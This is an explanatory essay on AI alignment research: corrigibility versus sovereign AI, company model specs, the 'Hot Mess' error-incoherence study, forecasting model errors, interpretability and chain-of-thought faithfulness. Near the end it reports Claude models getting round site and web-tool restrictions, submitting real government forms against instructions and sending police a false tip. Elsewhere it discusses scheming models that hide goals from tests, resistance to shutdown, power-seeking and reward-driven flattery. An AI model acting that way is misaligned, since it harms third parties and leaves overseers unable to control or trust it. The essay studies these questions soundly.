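In his November 2025 essay, Carlsmith proposes instead that we avoid building a system whose favourite world matters so much. He borrows Yudkowsky's term "sovereign" for an AI that people could trust to shape the whole future without accepting correction. A sovereign's values would have to be almost exactly right. A corrigible AI, by contrast, accepts instruction, correction and shutdown even where its values differ from ours. Most importantly, it rejects what Carlsmith calls rogue actions, such as escaping its developers' control or seizing power.

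This kind of refusal concerns the action itself rather than its long-term results. A woman who won't lie refuses to tell a lie now even if refusing will lead her to tell five next week, because she isn't trying to minimise the number of lies told in the world. Carlsmith wants AIs to treat instructions the same way. If someone orders such an AI to shut down, it complies, even though this means it will follow no instructions tomorrow. An AI that tried to maximise its total obedience over time would have a reason to resist.

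He thinks a system like this can have stranger motives than a sovereign could and still be safe. Suppose one AI refuses to lie because it values honesty, and another because it values "schmonesty", an alien concept that matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The second AI is dangerous only if one of those cases comes up and its different judgement leads to catastrophe. Honest people also disagree about odd cases, such as whether planning a surprise party involves lying, and most of us trust them anyway.

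Carlsmith compares refusing rogue actions to labelling photographs of cats, and sovereign AI to searching for the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no human would, so they evidently don't distinguish cats quite as we do, yet they can still label most new photographs correctly. Searching for the image a classifier rates most cat-like would be a much harsher test, because the search could exploit any difference between the classifier's criteria and ours. Carlsmith complains that people have argued for the fragility of value but not for the fragility of corrigibility. To argue for the latter, they would need to show that a slightly different rule for choosing actions, which gave the same results in training, would probably lead to catastrophic power-seeking.

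He concedes that alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI's good behaviour will generalise. If we knew that a classifier recognised cats exactly as people do, we could be more confident that it would label the next photograph correctly. Mislabelling a cat also does little harm, whereas a single mistake by an AI with a real chance to seize power might be disastrous. And an AI with a strange long-term goal might behave well in order to win its developers' trust, which classifiers don't do, so the comparison is no reason to trust such a system.

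Another difficulty is that developers want corrigible AIs to be good at getting things done. Suppose a company tells an AI to earn as much money as it can over ten years without breaking the law. The better the AI is at earning money, the more likely it is to find harmful methods that the law doesn't mention. Alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. Making the prohibitions broader or stronger causes other problems. An AI with too weak an aversion to lying will lie when enough is at stake, but one with an absolute prohibition might become obsessed with the tiny chance that something it says will count as a lie, which would make it very bad at tasks like forecasting the weather.

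In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers could keep an AI corrigible as it became more capable. A corrigible AI lets people change its goals, so it has to accept that they may undo everything it is working towards. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as a kind of injury to the AI's ability to steer. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay says that people hold to their principles partly because they find it rewarding to think well of themselves. Developers mostly reward AIs for results, so an AI's principles might be superficial compared with its powerful drive to finish the task.

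Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to be constantly in situations unlike its training, because it has more options. Carlsmith replies that developers could avoid a sudden jump by making an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then testing and retraining it at its new level before giving it more freedom. They could also keep checking a random sample of its work after release. If the AI couldn't tell which tasks they were checking, the unchecked ones wouldn't be unfamiliar situations.

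This is a sensible plan for systems whose work people can still judge, perhaps with help from other AIs. It gets harder to carry out as systems surpass the people checking them, and a company racing its rivals might not have the patience for it. Carlsmith doesn't claim much more than this. He thinks alien drives don't doom alignment by themselves, but he finds relying on them "extremely scary" and hopes that early AIs will help researchers find another way to build superintelligence.

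### Is human likeness safe?

Giving an AI human-like motives instead of alien ones would not reliably make it safe. Carlsmith uses "human-like" for motives built from human concepts, so a paperclip maximiser would qualify, without being safe, if it meant by "paperclip" what people mean. Motives that people actually have aren't reliably safe either. People seek power and sometimes abuse it. They also usually resist being killed or brainwashed, so an AI that was like them in this respect would resist shutdown and retraining. A model that learns its character from human writing will have been trained on few examples of people calmly accepting death or brainwashing.

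In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests copying only some human motives into AI. He is writing about a hypothetical AI that learns as the human brain does, not about language models. In his scenario, researchers have built such an AI, and it pursues its reward with complete indifference to people. Byrnes asks what they should reward it for instead. He reasons that if people can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too, and if people can't, we are in trouble whatever the AIs are like.

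Byrnes would start with what he calls Sympathy Reward, which makes an agent's experience better when it thinks a friend is happy and worse when it thinks the friend is suffering. On its own, this could produce an AI that straps everyone to tables and gives them heroin. He would therefore add Approval Reward, which works in a similar way when the friend is thinking about the agent. He argues that in people this leads to a wish to be liked, and eventually to pride in being honest, helpful and respectful of what others want. He would leave out people's bloodlust, status-seeking, urge to pick fights and pleasure in their enemies' suffering.

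The AI would also have to direct these feelings at the right things. People seem to rely on cues such as faces, voices and touch, which work well for relatives but are less clear for flies. An AI might care as little about people as people do about bacteria. Or it might care so much about teddy bears that it gave them resources that people needed.

Byrnes is especially unsure whether these motives would survive a great imbalance of power, and he debates the question with himself as a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that Byrnes pictures himself getting caught when he is tempted to lie, but a superintelligence could lie to people with no chance of getting caught. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash them into adoring it. The optimist answers that people also try to live up to the standards of Jesus, or even of a cartoon character, whom they can't brainwash. The optimist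 also notes that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble.

One statesman isn't much evidence, and even Lee needed many people's cooperation. No human has ever been able to manage without everyone else, as a superintelligence might, so we have no historical evidence of how decently a human would behave in that position. The optimist's point about imagined judges is stronger, because it describes a motive that doesn't depend on anyone finding out. Byrnes thinks his scenario would probably end in human extinction, and he doesn't present any of this as a solution. He says he is looking for plans that are merely "doomed" rather than "super-doomed".

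Byrnes's and Carlsmith's proposals both rely on an AI that refuses certain actions even when they would bring about more of what it wants. Byrnes thinks such refusals require something like human pride, whereas Carlsmith thinks a less human-like mechanism might be enough, provided it works in the situations that matter.

### What developers say they want

AI companies have started publishing descriptions of the motives and conduct they want from their models. OpenAI reorganised its description, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, it now has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The first is the foundation and means understanding what people want and value instead of following their words literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene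 su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user comparing job offers. The model can take into account that she once said she wanted predictable hours, as long as it tells her it is doing so and lets her correct it. The new version also gives explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, puts much more emphasis on control. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that the code describes the company's models as subordinate, aligned and contained. They must not resist correction or shutdown, expand their own goals or hide their reasoning. If a model can't finish a task without breaking the code, it has to fail the task. This is close to the refusal Carlsmith describes, where a rule excludes some actions however useful they would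 be. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) adds that neither the businesses deploying a model nor their users can override these requirements.

Both companies want corrigible systems rather than sovereign ones. They say less about whether a model should resemble a person, and Anthropic's approach to that question differs from theirs. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the gap may have widened, because OpenAI removed sections that told its models to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI classed this as deleting guidance on style, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style.

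Microsoft goes furthest in discouraging human likeness. Its draft code bars models from claiming feelings or consciousness because imitating such states "increases the challenge of containment, control, and alignment", as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. The draft also says flatly that Microsoft's models are not conscious. By contrast, Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that Anthropic's constitution describes the company as "deeply uncertain" whether Claude can have sentience or moral status.

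Microsoft has a point, because a model that talks as if it feared death could give people a reason not to switch it off. But forbidding a model to talk about feelings won't necessarily remove its human-like traits. If the persona account is right, a model infers its own character from the behaviour that training rewards. Training it to deny having feelings might teach it that it is a tool, or that it is a character who hides its feelings.

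Rules and character also fail in different ways. People can check fairly easily whether a model has broken a specific rule, but a capable planner may find harmful actions that no rule covers. A good character could lead a model to refuse those too, but it is much harder to test for, and a model with strong convictions might decide that it is right to resist its developers. None of the companies can yet be sure that its models will behave as it intends. OpenAI says that its current models don't fully reflect the Model Spec, and Microsoft doesn't expect a revised version of its code to guide training until 2027.

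## Whether errors become harder to foresee as capability grows

Developers who can't be sure a model will behave as they intend would at least like to know how it will fail. It might consistently pursue the wrong goal, or it might fail erratically, and each kind of failure makes a different kind of forecast unreliable.

Suppose a florist uses two couriers. One has the wrong address for the hospital, so he takes every hospital order to a dentist across town. The other has the right address but gets lost on one trip in 20. If the florist assumes the first courier knows where the hospital is, she will be wrong about every hospital order, but once she discovers his mistake, she can predict where the flowers will end up. She can predict that the second courier will get lost on about five of his next 100 trips, but not which five.

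The two couriers also need different tests. If the first has so far delivered only to private houses, the florist can't see the problem from his perfect record, but a single trip to the hospital would reveal it. The AI that ran to the end of the level in CoinRun, wherever the coin was, failed like the first courier. One successful trip by the second courier shows very little, so the florist must watch him make the same trip many times to learn how often he gets lost.

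People who can't foresee Stockfish's moves can still forecast that it will win, because they know its goal and it rarely blunders. That forecast would be unreliable if they were wrong about its goal or if it blundered often.

### From a survey to a measurement

In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. To test it, he enlisted 14 scientists he knew, some of whom listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and organisations. Five raters ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well their behaviour fitted a single consistent set of goals. He didn't tell the raters his hypothesis. Within each category, the entities that seemed more intelligent to one group seemed less coherent to the other.

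This was a small survey of opinions, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed a lot about coherence. He also noted that clever creatures might only look incoherent. A crow may be as single-minded as a sea anemone, but people understand fewer of its actions. A superintelligence's best plans could look erratic to people for the same reason.

A less coherent agent can still be more effective than a more coherent one. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. By this measure, an AI with 100 units of ability that wastes 80 per cent of them still applies 20 to its goal, while a person with 10 units who wastes 10 per cent applies 9. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* makes the related objection that what matters is how much a system influences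 its surroundings.

Sohl-Dickstein later worked with a team that used measurements instead of opinions. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all current in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, fixed real software bugs, and answered safety questions on subjects such as being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For the science and general knowledge questions, it made three attempts with each of ten different sets of sample questions in the prompt.

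They split a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model repeats the same mistakes on every attempt, and close to 1 if nearly all the error comes from differences between attempts.

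In the coding tasks, for example, an attempt scores 1 for each unit test (an automatic check of what the program does) it passes and 0 for each it fails. If a model fails a test in a share *p* of its attempts, its error on that test is *p*, of which *p*² is squared bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance.

Suppose an older model faces 100 tests and fails the same 20 on every attempt. A newer model has trouble with the same 20 tests but fails each of them in only one attempt out of ten.

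| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Squared bias | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.018 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.9 |

The newer model makes a tenth as many errors as the older one but has a much higher error-incoherence score. Someone who has seen one attempt by the older model can predict all its others perfectly. Nobody can do that for the newer model, but a forecaster who guesses that it will pass every test will be right 98 per cent of the time. Error-incoherence describes the kind of mistakes a model makes, not how many, so a rising score doesn't mean that the model as a whole is becoming harder to predict.

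For multiple-choice questions, the main measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is now the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Suppose there are two options and a model gives the right one 90 per cent on its first attempt and 10 per cent on its second. Its average error is 1.20. The bias is the error of a consensus, which is formed by taking the geometric mean of each option's probabilities across the attempts and rescaling the results to add up to one. Here the consensus is 50 per cent for each option, so the bias is 0.69. The remaining 0.51 is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.42.

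### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest result is that, in all the main comparisons, errors were more erratic on questions that led models to reason for longer or take more actions. In one extreme example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

Harder questions generally take longer, so this pattern could just reflect difficulty. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each science question into a longer half and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one. They found the same result on the coding tasks when they split attempts by number of actions.

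This rules out the simplest explanation but doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. A model that is split between two answers will probably reason for longer and also be less consistent about which one it picks. A long argument may also make more of the options look right than a short one would. But telling a model to reason for longer made the errors of every model except Sonnet 4 slightly less erratic. Whatever the cause, a forecaster can still treat long reasoning as a sign that another attempt might go differently.

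Averaging several attempts reduces variance but does not change bias. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, as expected from theory. If squared bias and variance are both 0.10, for example, averaging ten attempts cuts the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.09. Averaging works for exam questions but often not for an agent acting in the world, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

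The results on model size are mixed. The researchers ranked the difficulty of the general knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining mistakes were less erratic on the easy questions but somewhat more erratic on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models also became more erratic on the hardest general knowledge questions as they grew, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't. For Qwen3, the length of a model's reasoning predicted error-incoherence much better than its size did.

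Hägele and colleagues also tested whether a network learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal reliably. They used a simple program, called an optimizer, that looks for the lowest point of the bowl-shaped function

*f*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)<sup>T</sup>*A*(*x* − *b*)

where *x* is a position in four dimensions, *b* is the lowest point and *A* sets the shape of the bowl. The bowl curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, which makes it awkward to descend. The optimizer took short downhill steps of fixed length from 20,000 starting points, and the researchers trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million weights to predict each step. Each network then had to make its own way down, taking 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 new starting points.

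Larger networks finished closer to the bottom. As network size increased, the average finishing point approached the bottom faster than the scatter around that average shrank, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. However, the scatter came from different starting points, because each network always chose the most likely next digit and would have repeated the same path from the same start. The experiment therefore measures something slightly different from inconsistency between repeated attempts.

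### Does this tell us how a superintelligence would fail?

The paper suggests that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. In its example, an AI sets out to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the paper conflates its technical measure of incoherence with the ordinary meaning of the word. It gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of this model's tiny error is variance, so it scores as almost completely incoherent, but it might still be very good at pursuing goals that are bad for people. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would score as perfectly coherent.

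The reply also points out that bias can come from a lack of ability. The small networks that missed the bottom of the bowl were aiming for it but were bad at getting there, so their steady errors reveal little about how an AI with a wrong goal would behave. A commenter added that in many games, such as matching pennies with equal prizes, the best strategy is to choose at random. An excellent player would vary from one attempt to the next, and the measure could treat this as noise. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure also lumps together at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

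The paper's theoretical argument is no more convincing. In a mathematical sense, systems that pursue one fixed goal make up a vanishingly small share of all systems that change over time, so Hägele and colleagues say nobody should expect AIs to be such systems without considerable effort. But systems that write grammatical English are just as rare in this sense, and training still produces them because it doesn't pick systems at random. One of the paper's authors agreed in the discussion, saying that almost every interesting property takes hard work to instil. AI companies are now working hard to make models finish long projects.

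Members of the "Hot Mess" team, replying under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. One suggested the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency", and said the team hadn't studied how many errors models make or whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. That member also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Another apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper.

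Hägele and colleagues then revised both. They now call the measure "error-incoherence", and their revised blog post describes its link with longer tasks as "our most robust finding" and its link with intelligence as inconsistent. The post also says that the method needs tasks with well-defined right answers, which limits what it can measure about hidden or open-ended goals. The paper's abstract still predicts that AIs will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

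The team defended that prediction by arguing that measured trends are a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments. They also denied that the paper ignores scheming, in which an AI hides a goal of its own. They argued that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome people don't want, so its failures would count as bias. This is right if the schemer acts on its goal during the test. But a schemer that answers every test question as well as it can while waiting for a better opportunity would make the same scattered mistakes as an honest model.

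One commenter gave the best argument that the results are relevant. If an AI's skills carried over to new situations much better than its good intentions did, it would competently pursue the wrong thing in those situations, and its failures would be consistent. Erratic failures are therefore some evidence against that worry. But the same commenter called them "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI would be more prone to confusion than to scheming, which seems about right.

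Hägele and colleagues also note that part of a model's bias can come from developers rewarding the wrong thing, and that better training towards the wrong target doesn't remove that part. They think their tasks had no serious problem of this kind, but they worry that where developers do reward the wrong thing, this steady error would come to dominate as models grew more capable and their other errors disappeared. For example, an AI trained to get high ratings from customers might at first annoy some of them by accident. Later it might reliably flatter them all, which would make its remaining errors very consistent. So the paper's reasoning doesn't imply that a very capable system's failures would mostly be erratic.

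### What people expect models to get right

Whether an error surprises people also depends on what they expected. Someone who can solve differential equations can nearly always add up a restaurant bill, so people tend to assume that a model that solves hard problems will also solve easy ones.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 *Nature* paper led by Lexin Zhou, tested this assumption on several families of models, using tasks such as addition and anagrams. The models did better on questions that people found easier, so human expectations were of some use. But even with the larger models, there was no level of difficulty, however low, at which users could rely on the model to make no mistakes or on people to spot them. Early models often avoided answering. Later ones more often gave wrong answers that looked sensible, and people checking the answers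 frequently missed errors on hard questions.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied how people form such expectations. They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people judge whether a model will get a question right after seeing it get another right or wrong. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' actual abilities often followed a different pattern. When mistakes were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. Someone who has seen a weak model get a sum wrong won't let it do her accounts, but she may trust a stronger model with them because it explained calculus well.

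The models in both studies are old, so their particular mistakes are a poor guide to current systems. The findings about people may stay relevant longer, because users still judge a new model from a handful of conversations.

### Predicting success question by question

Statistical methods can do much better than these everyday guesses. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, set out to predict which individual questions a model would get right. An average score, such as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8 per cent on a well-known mathematics exam, doesn't show which questions the model failed.

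The researchers wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science, or understanding what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to a top category of 5 or more. A language model used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

In the paper's simplified example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model will probably fail because the demand on the second scale exceeds its ability there, and its high ability on the third scale doesn't compensate. A system can therefore be brilliant at one thing and fail at another that a person finds easy, without being erratic.

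The researchers trained a separate statistical program for each of 15 models to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. Each program used the 18 demands and a measure of how hard the answer would be to guess. A program's score was how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score, weighted towards the more accurate models, was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks the programs hadn't seen and 0.75 on whole benchmarks they hadn't seen.

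The predictions were also well calibrated. Predicted chances of success differed from actual success rates by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and about four on unseen benchmarks.

If capability made mistakes harder to foresee, these scores should have been lower for better models. Within the Llama family, they were higher:

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Prediction score on familiar tasks |
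|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.6% | 0.785 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 46.3% | 0.820 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 64.5% | 0.860 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.3% | 0.870 |

Part of this trend may come from the choice of questions. Zhou and colleagues note that the set had few questions easy enough for the weakest models to reliably get right, or hard enough for the strongest to reliably get wrong. The trend also doesn't hold across all the models. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, scored 0.853, below the less accurate GPT-4o at 0.882. On unseen benchmarks, predictions also worsened more for models that reason before answering than for the others. Still, the study is good evidence that greater ability doesn't automatically make a model's mistakes harder to predict.

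But it mostly covers questions with known answers and includes few tasks in which a model has to act and adapt. A forecaster who can predict whether an agent will finish a job may be unable to predict what else it will do along the way.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports some failures of this kind, in which Claude models exploited a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, and got around restrictions on data and on their own web tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier that year.

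Most of this behaviour was what Anthropic calls persistence, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. When a model couldn't finish a task as instructed, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. This tendency is fairly steady, and a forecaster could expect it from training that rewards finished tasks, but she couldn't have listed the websites or the workarounds in advance.

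Other cases look more like accidents. One model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by mistake. Another, Claude Haiku 4.5, had instructions to stop before the final step of a form, but submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working through sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited steps such as logging in, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was making up example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. An observer who saw only the tip might well have taken it for deliberate deception, so a single action can be weak evidence about which kind of failure produced it. Anthropic could learn more by running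 the model many times in a simulation of the same situation. If the model submitted the form nearly every time, the fault would be consistent, but if it did so once in 50 attempts, an ordinary test would probably have missed the problem.

The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents such harm during testing even if nobody can predict which form a model would fill in.

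## Whether more capable systems are harder to see inside

Anthropic's staff read the transcript and concluded that Haiku 4.5 wasn't trying to deceive the Philadelphia police. That conclusion depends on how closely the transcript matches what went on in the network, and some researchers expect the match to get worse. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Pachocki told reporters that as models become more capable, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" (Greg Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

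His remark is about what models can do, while opacity is about why they do it. Opacity has at least four sources: the size of the network, concepts that humans lack, a gap between the reasons a model writes down and the ones that drive its answers, and limits on what outsiders may inspect. A woman who wants to know why a bank refused her a loan could face similar obstacles. Her file might run to 40,000 pages, or it might be short but full of jargon she never learned. The bank might give her a reason that had nothing to do with the decision, or refuse to let her see the file at all. Each obstacle needs a different remedy, since hiring a hundred readers would help her with a long file but not with one the bank withheld.

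### Reading a very large network

The developers of a language model can look up every weight in it and record the activity of every neuron while it works, but there are an enormous number of these values and none is labelled. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how interpretability researchers, who try to read a network's internal states in human terms, have attempted to label them. They first looked for neurons that each stood for one concept, such as a neuron that was active whenever the text was about cats, but didn't find them.

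In 2023 researchers had more success interpreting combinations of neurons than single neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 might be active together for cats, and neurons 1 and 3 for chairs. A network with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, which would explain how it could represent millions of concepts. Researchers used smaller AIs to sort through the combinations, and in a toy network of 512 neurons they found a combination that seemed to represent God.

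This kind of mapping worked much less well on real language models. Different teams mapped the same model and got different maps. A combination of neurons with a neat label such as "God" might also become active on text unrelated to religion. Lie detectors based on the maps generally did no better than simpler ones.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on studying single neurons too early. Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes much of the essay. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, because each can do a different job. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90 per cent of these half-neurons have one main job, often with small related side jobs. He thinks researchers can now understand most neurons even in models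 with trillions of weights.

Some people at OpenAI called this result a great moment in the history of science, while several interpretability researchers called it fine. Mowshowitz's view is somewhere in between. He points out that the 90 per cent figure isn't directly comparable with an earlier 1.7 per cent, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* is enthusiastic about the result but still describes the field as very far from solving its problem.

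Labelling every neuron wouldn't explain what the network does. Someone could know the job of every employee in a company of 100,000 and have no idea why it bought a rival. Small gaps in the labelling also compound. If 90 per cent of neurons have clear labels, scattered at random, and an answer depends on a chain of 20 neurons, the chance that all 20 are clear is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 per cent.

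Anthropic researchers reported a compatible result in November 2026, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. The "neuron basis" describes a network by its individual neurons instead of by combinations of them. The researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. It could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, and an observer could then use the context to work out which one it is contributing.

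A few weeks later, Anthropic's interpretability team nevertheless stopped treating a complete account of a model's mechanisms as its main aim. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that such an account had proved difficult, and that the team would move to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into ordinary text were proving more tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

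A translation of a network's internal activity can be fluent and wrong. Researchers can check one by interfering with the network. If a pattern translates as "the user is testing me", suppressing it should make the model behave more as it does with ordinary users. This is slow, and some activity may not translate at all. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude has a small set of internal representations it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing. A translator could translate the small set very well and still miss what happens in the automatic processing.

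Size seems to be the least worrying of the four sources. Developers can often make a model more capable by training it longer, without making it larger. AI systems can also do much of the labelling. If Cammarata is right, large networks are easier to read neuron by neuron than most researchers had feared. Researchers still don't know how to explain a whole network from its parts, but they had that problem with much smaller language models too.

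### Concepts that people lack

A network in which every neuron represents a single concept could still be hard to understand if people have no words for those concepts. This may become more common as systems improve, because a system that outperforms every human in a field may have learned patterns that people missed. But it might just be faster, as Deep Blue was when it beat Kasparov using ideas about chess that people had given it.

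AlphaZero is a better test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, later published in PNAS), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that humans didn't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They took positions in which AlphaZero had found a best line of play and had also considered some inferior ones. They then looked for a direction in the network's activity that separated the good line from a bad one at every step:

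*v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup>

Here *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> is the network's activity *t* moves into the good line, *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> is its activity *t* moves into the bad one, and the list of numbers *v* is the candidate concept. Many lists would satisfy this condition, so the researchers favoured one with few nonzero entries to keep the concept simple.

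A direction like this might be an accident of the positions Schut and colleagues chose, so they tried to teach each concept to a weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on positions that illustrated the concept. They kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. They also dropped concepts that patterns from human games could explain just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games could.

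Four top grandmasters worked on the concepts that remained. Each first tried to solve some positions unaided, then saw AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

Four grandmasters is a small sample. If the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to get better or worse, all four would still improve one time in 16. Practice alone might also have helped, and the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who did the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers. Still, the result makes it plausible that the best human players can learn things about chess from AlphaZero that they didn't already know.

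The study can't show how much of what AlphaZero knows grandmasters could never learn, because it dropped any concept that a weaker network failed to pick up. The grandmasters were therefore never tested on the hardest ideas. They were also some of the best players alive, and a safety inspector is unlikely to be that good at whatever a superintelligence is doing. A grandmaster who learns to find the right move more often may still be unable to explain why AlphaZero plays it, which is what someone inspecting the system would want to know.

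Language models should have fewer concepts that people lack than AlphaZero does, because they start from human writing. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that patterns in a network's activity, including those behind its assistant persona, mostly keep their meaning after post-training. This advantage could shrink as developers do more reinforcement learning. But researchers have no standard way to count such concepts, so the expectation that this kind of opacity will grow rests on argument, not a measured trend.

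### Written reasons and real ones

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers have other models read these chains and flag signs of misbehaviour. Text is far easier to interpret than neurons, but it helps only if it at least partly reflects how the model reached its answer.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer. They cut the reasoning off partway or inserted a mistake, then had the model answer. If the answer stayed the same, the written reasoning probably hadn't produced it. They also compared how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without reasoning. On most tasks, the written reasoning made less difference to the answers of the larger, more capable models.

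Those models are long out of date, and the finding has an innocent explanation. A child who adds 17 and 25 on paper needs the carried digit. Her teacher can do the sum in her head and then write the steps on the board for the class. Those steps are honest, but inserting a mistake into them wouldn't change the teacher's answer. More capable models can likewise do more without writing anything down, whether or not they are hiding anything.

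Another kind of test checks whether a model mentions something known to have influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was presumably the cause, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it. A model that switched on 40 questions and acknowledged the hint on ten of them would score 25 per cent.

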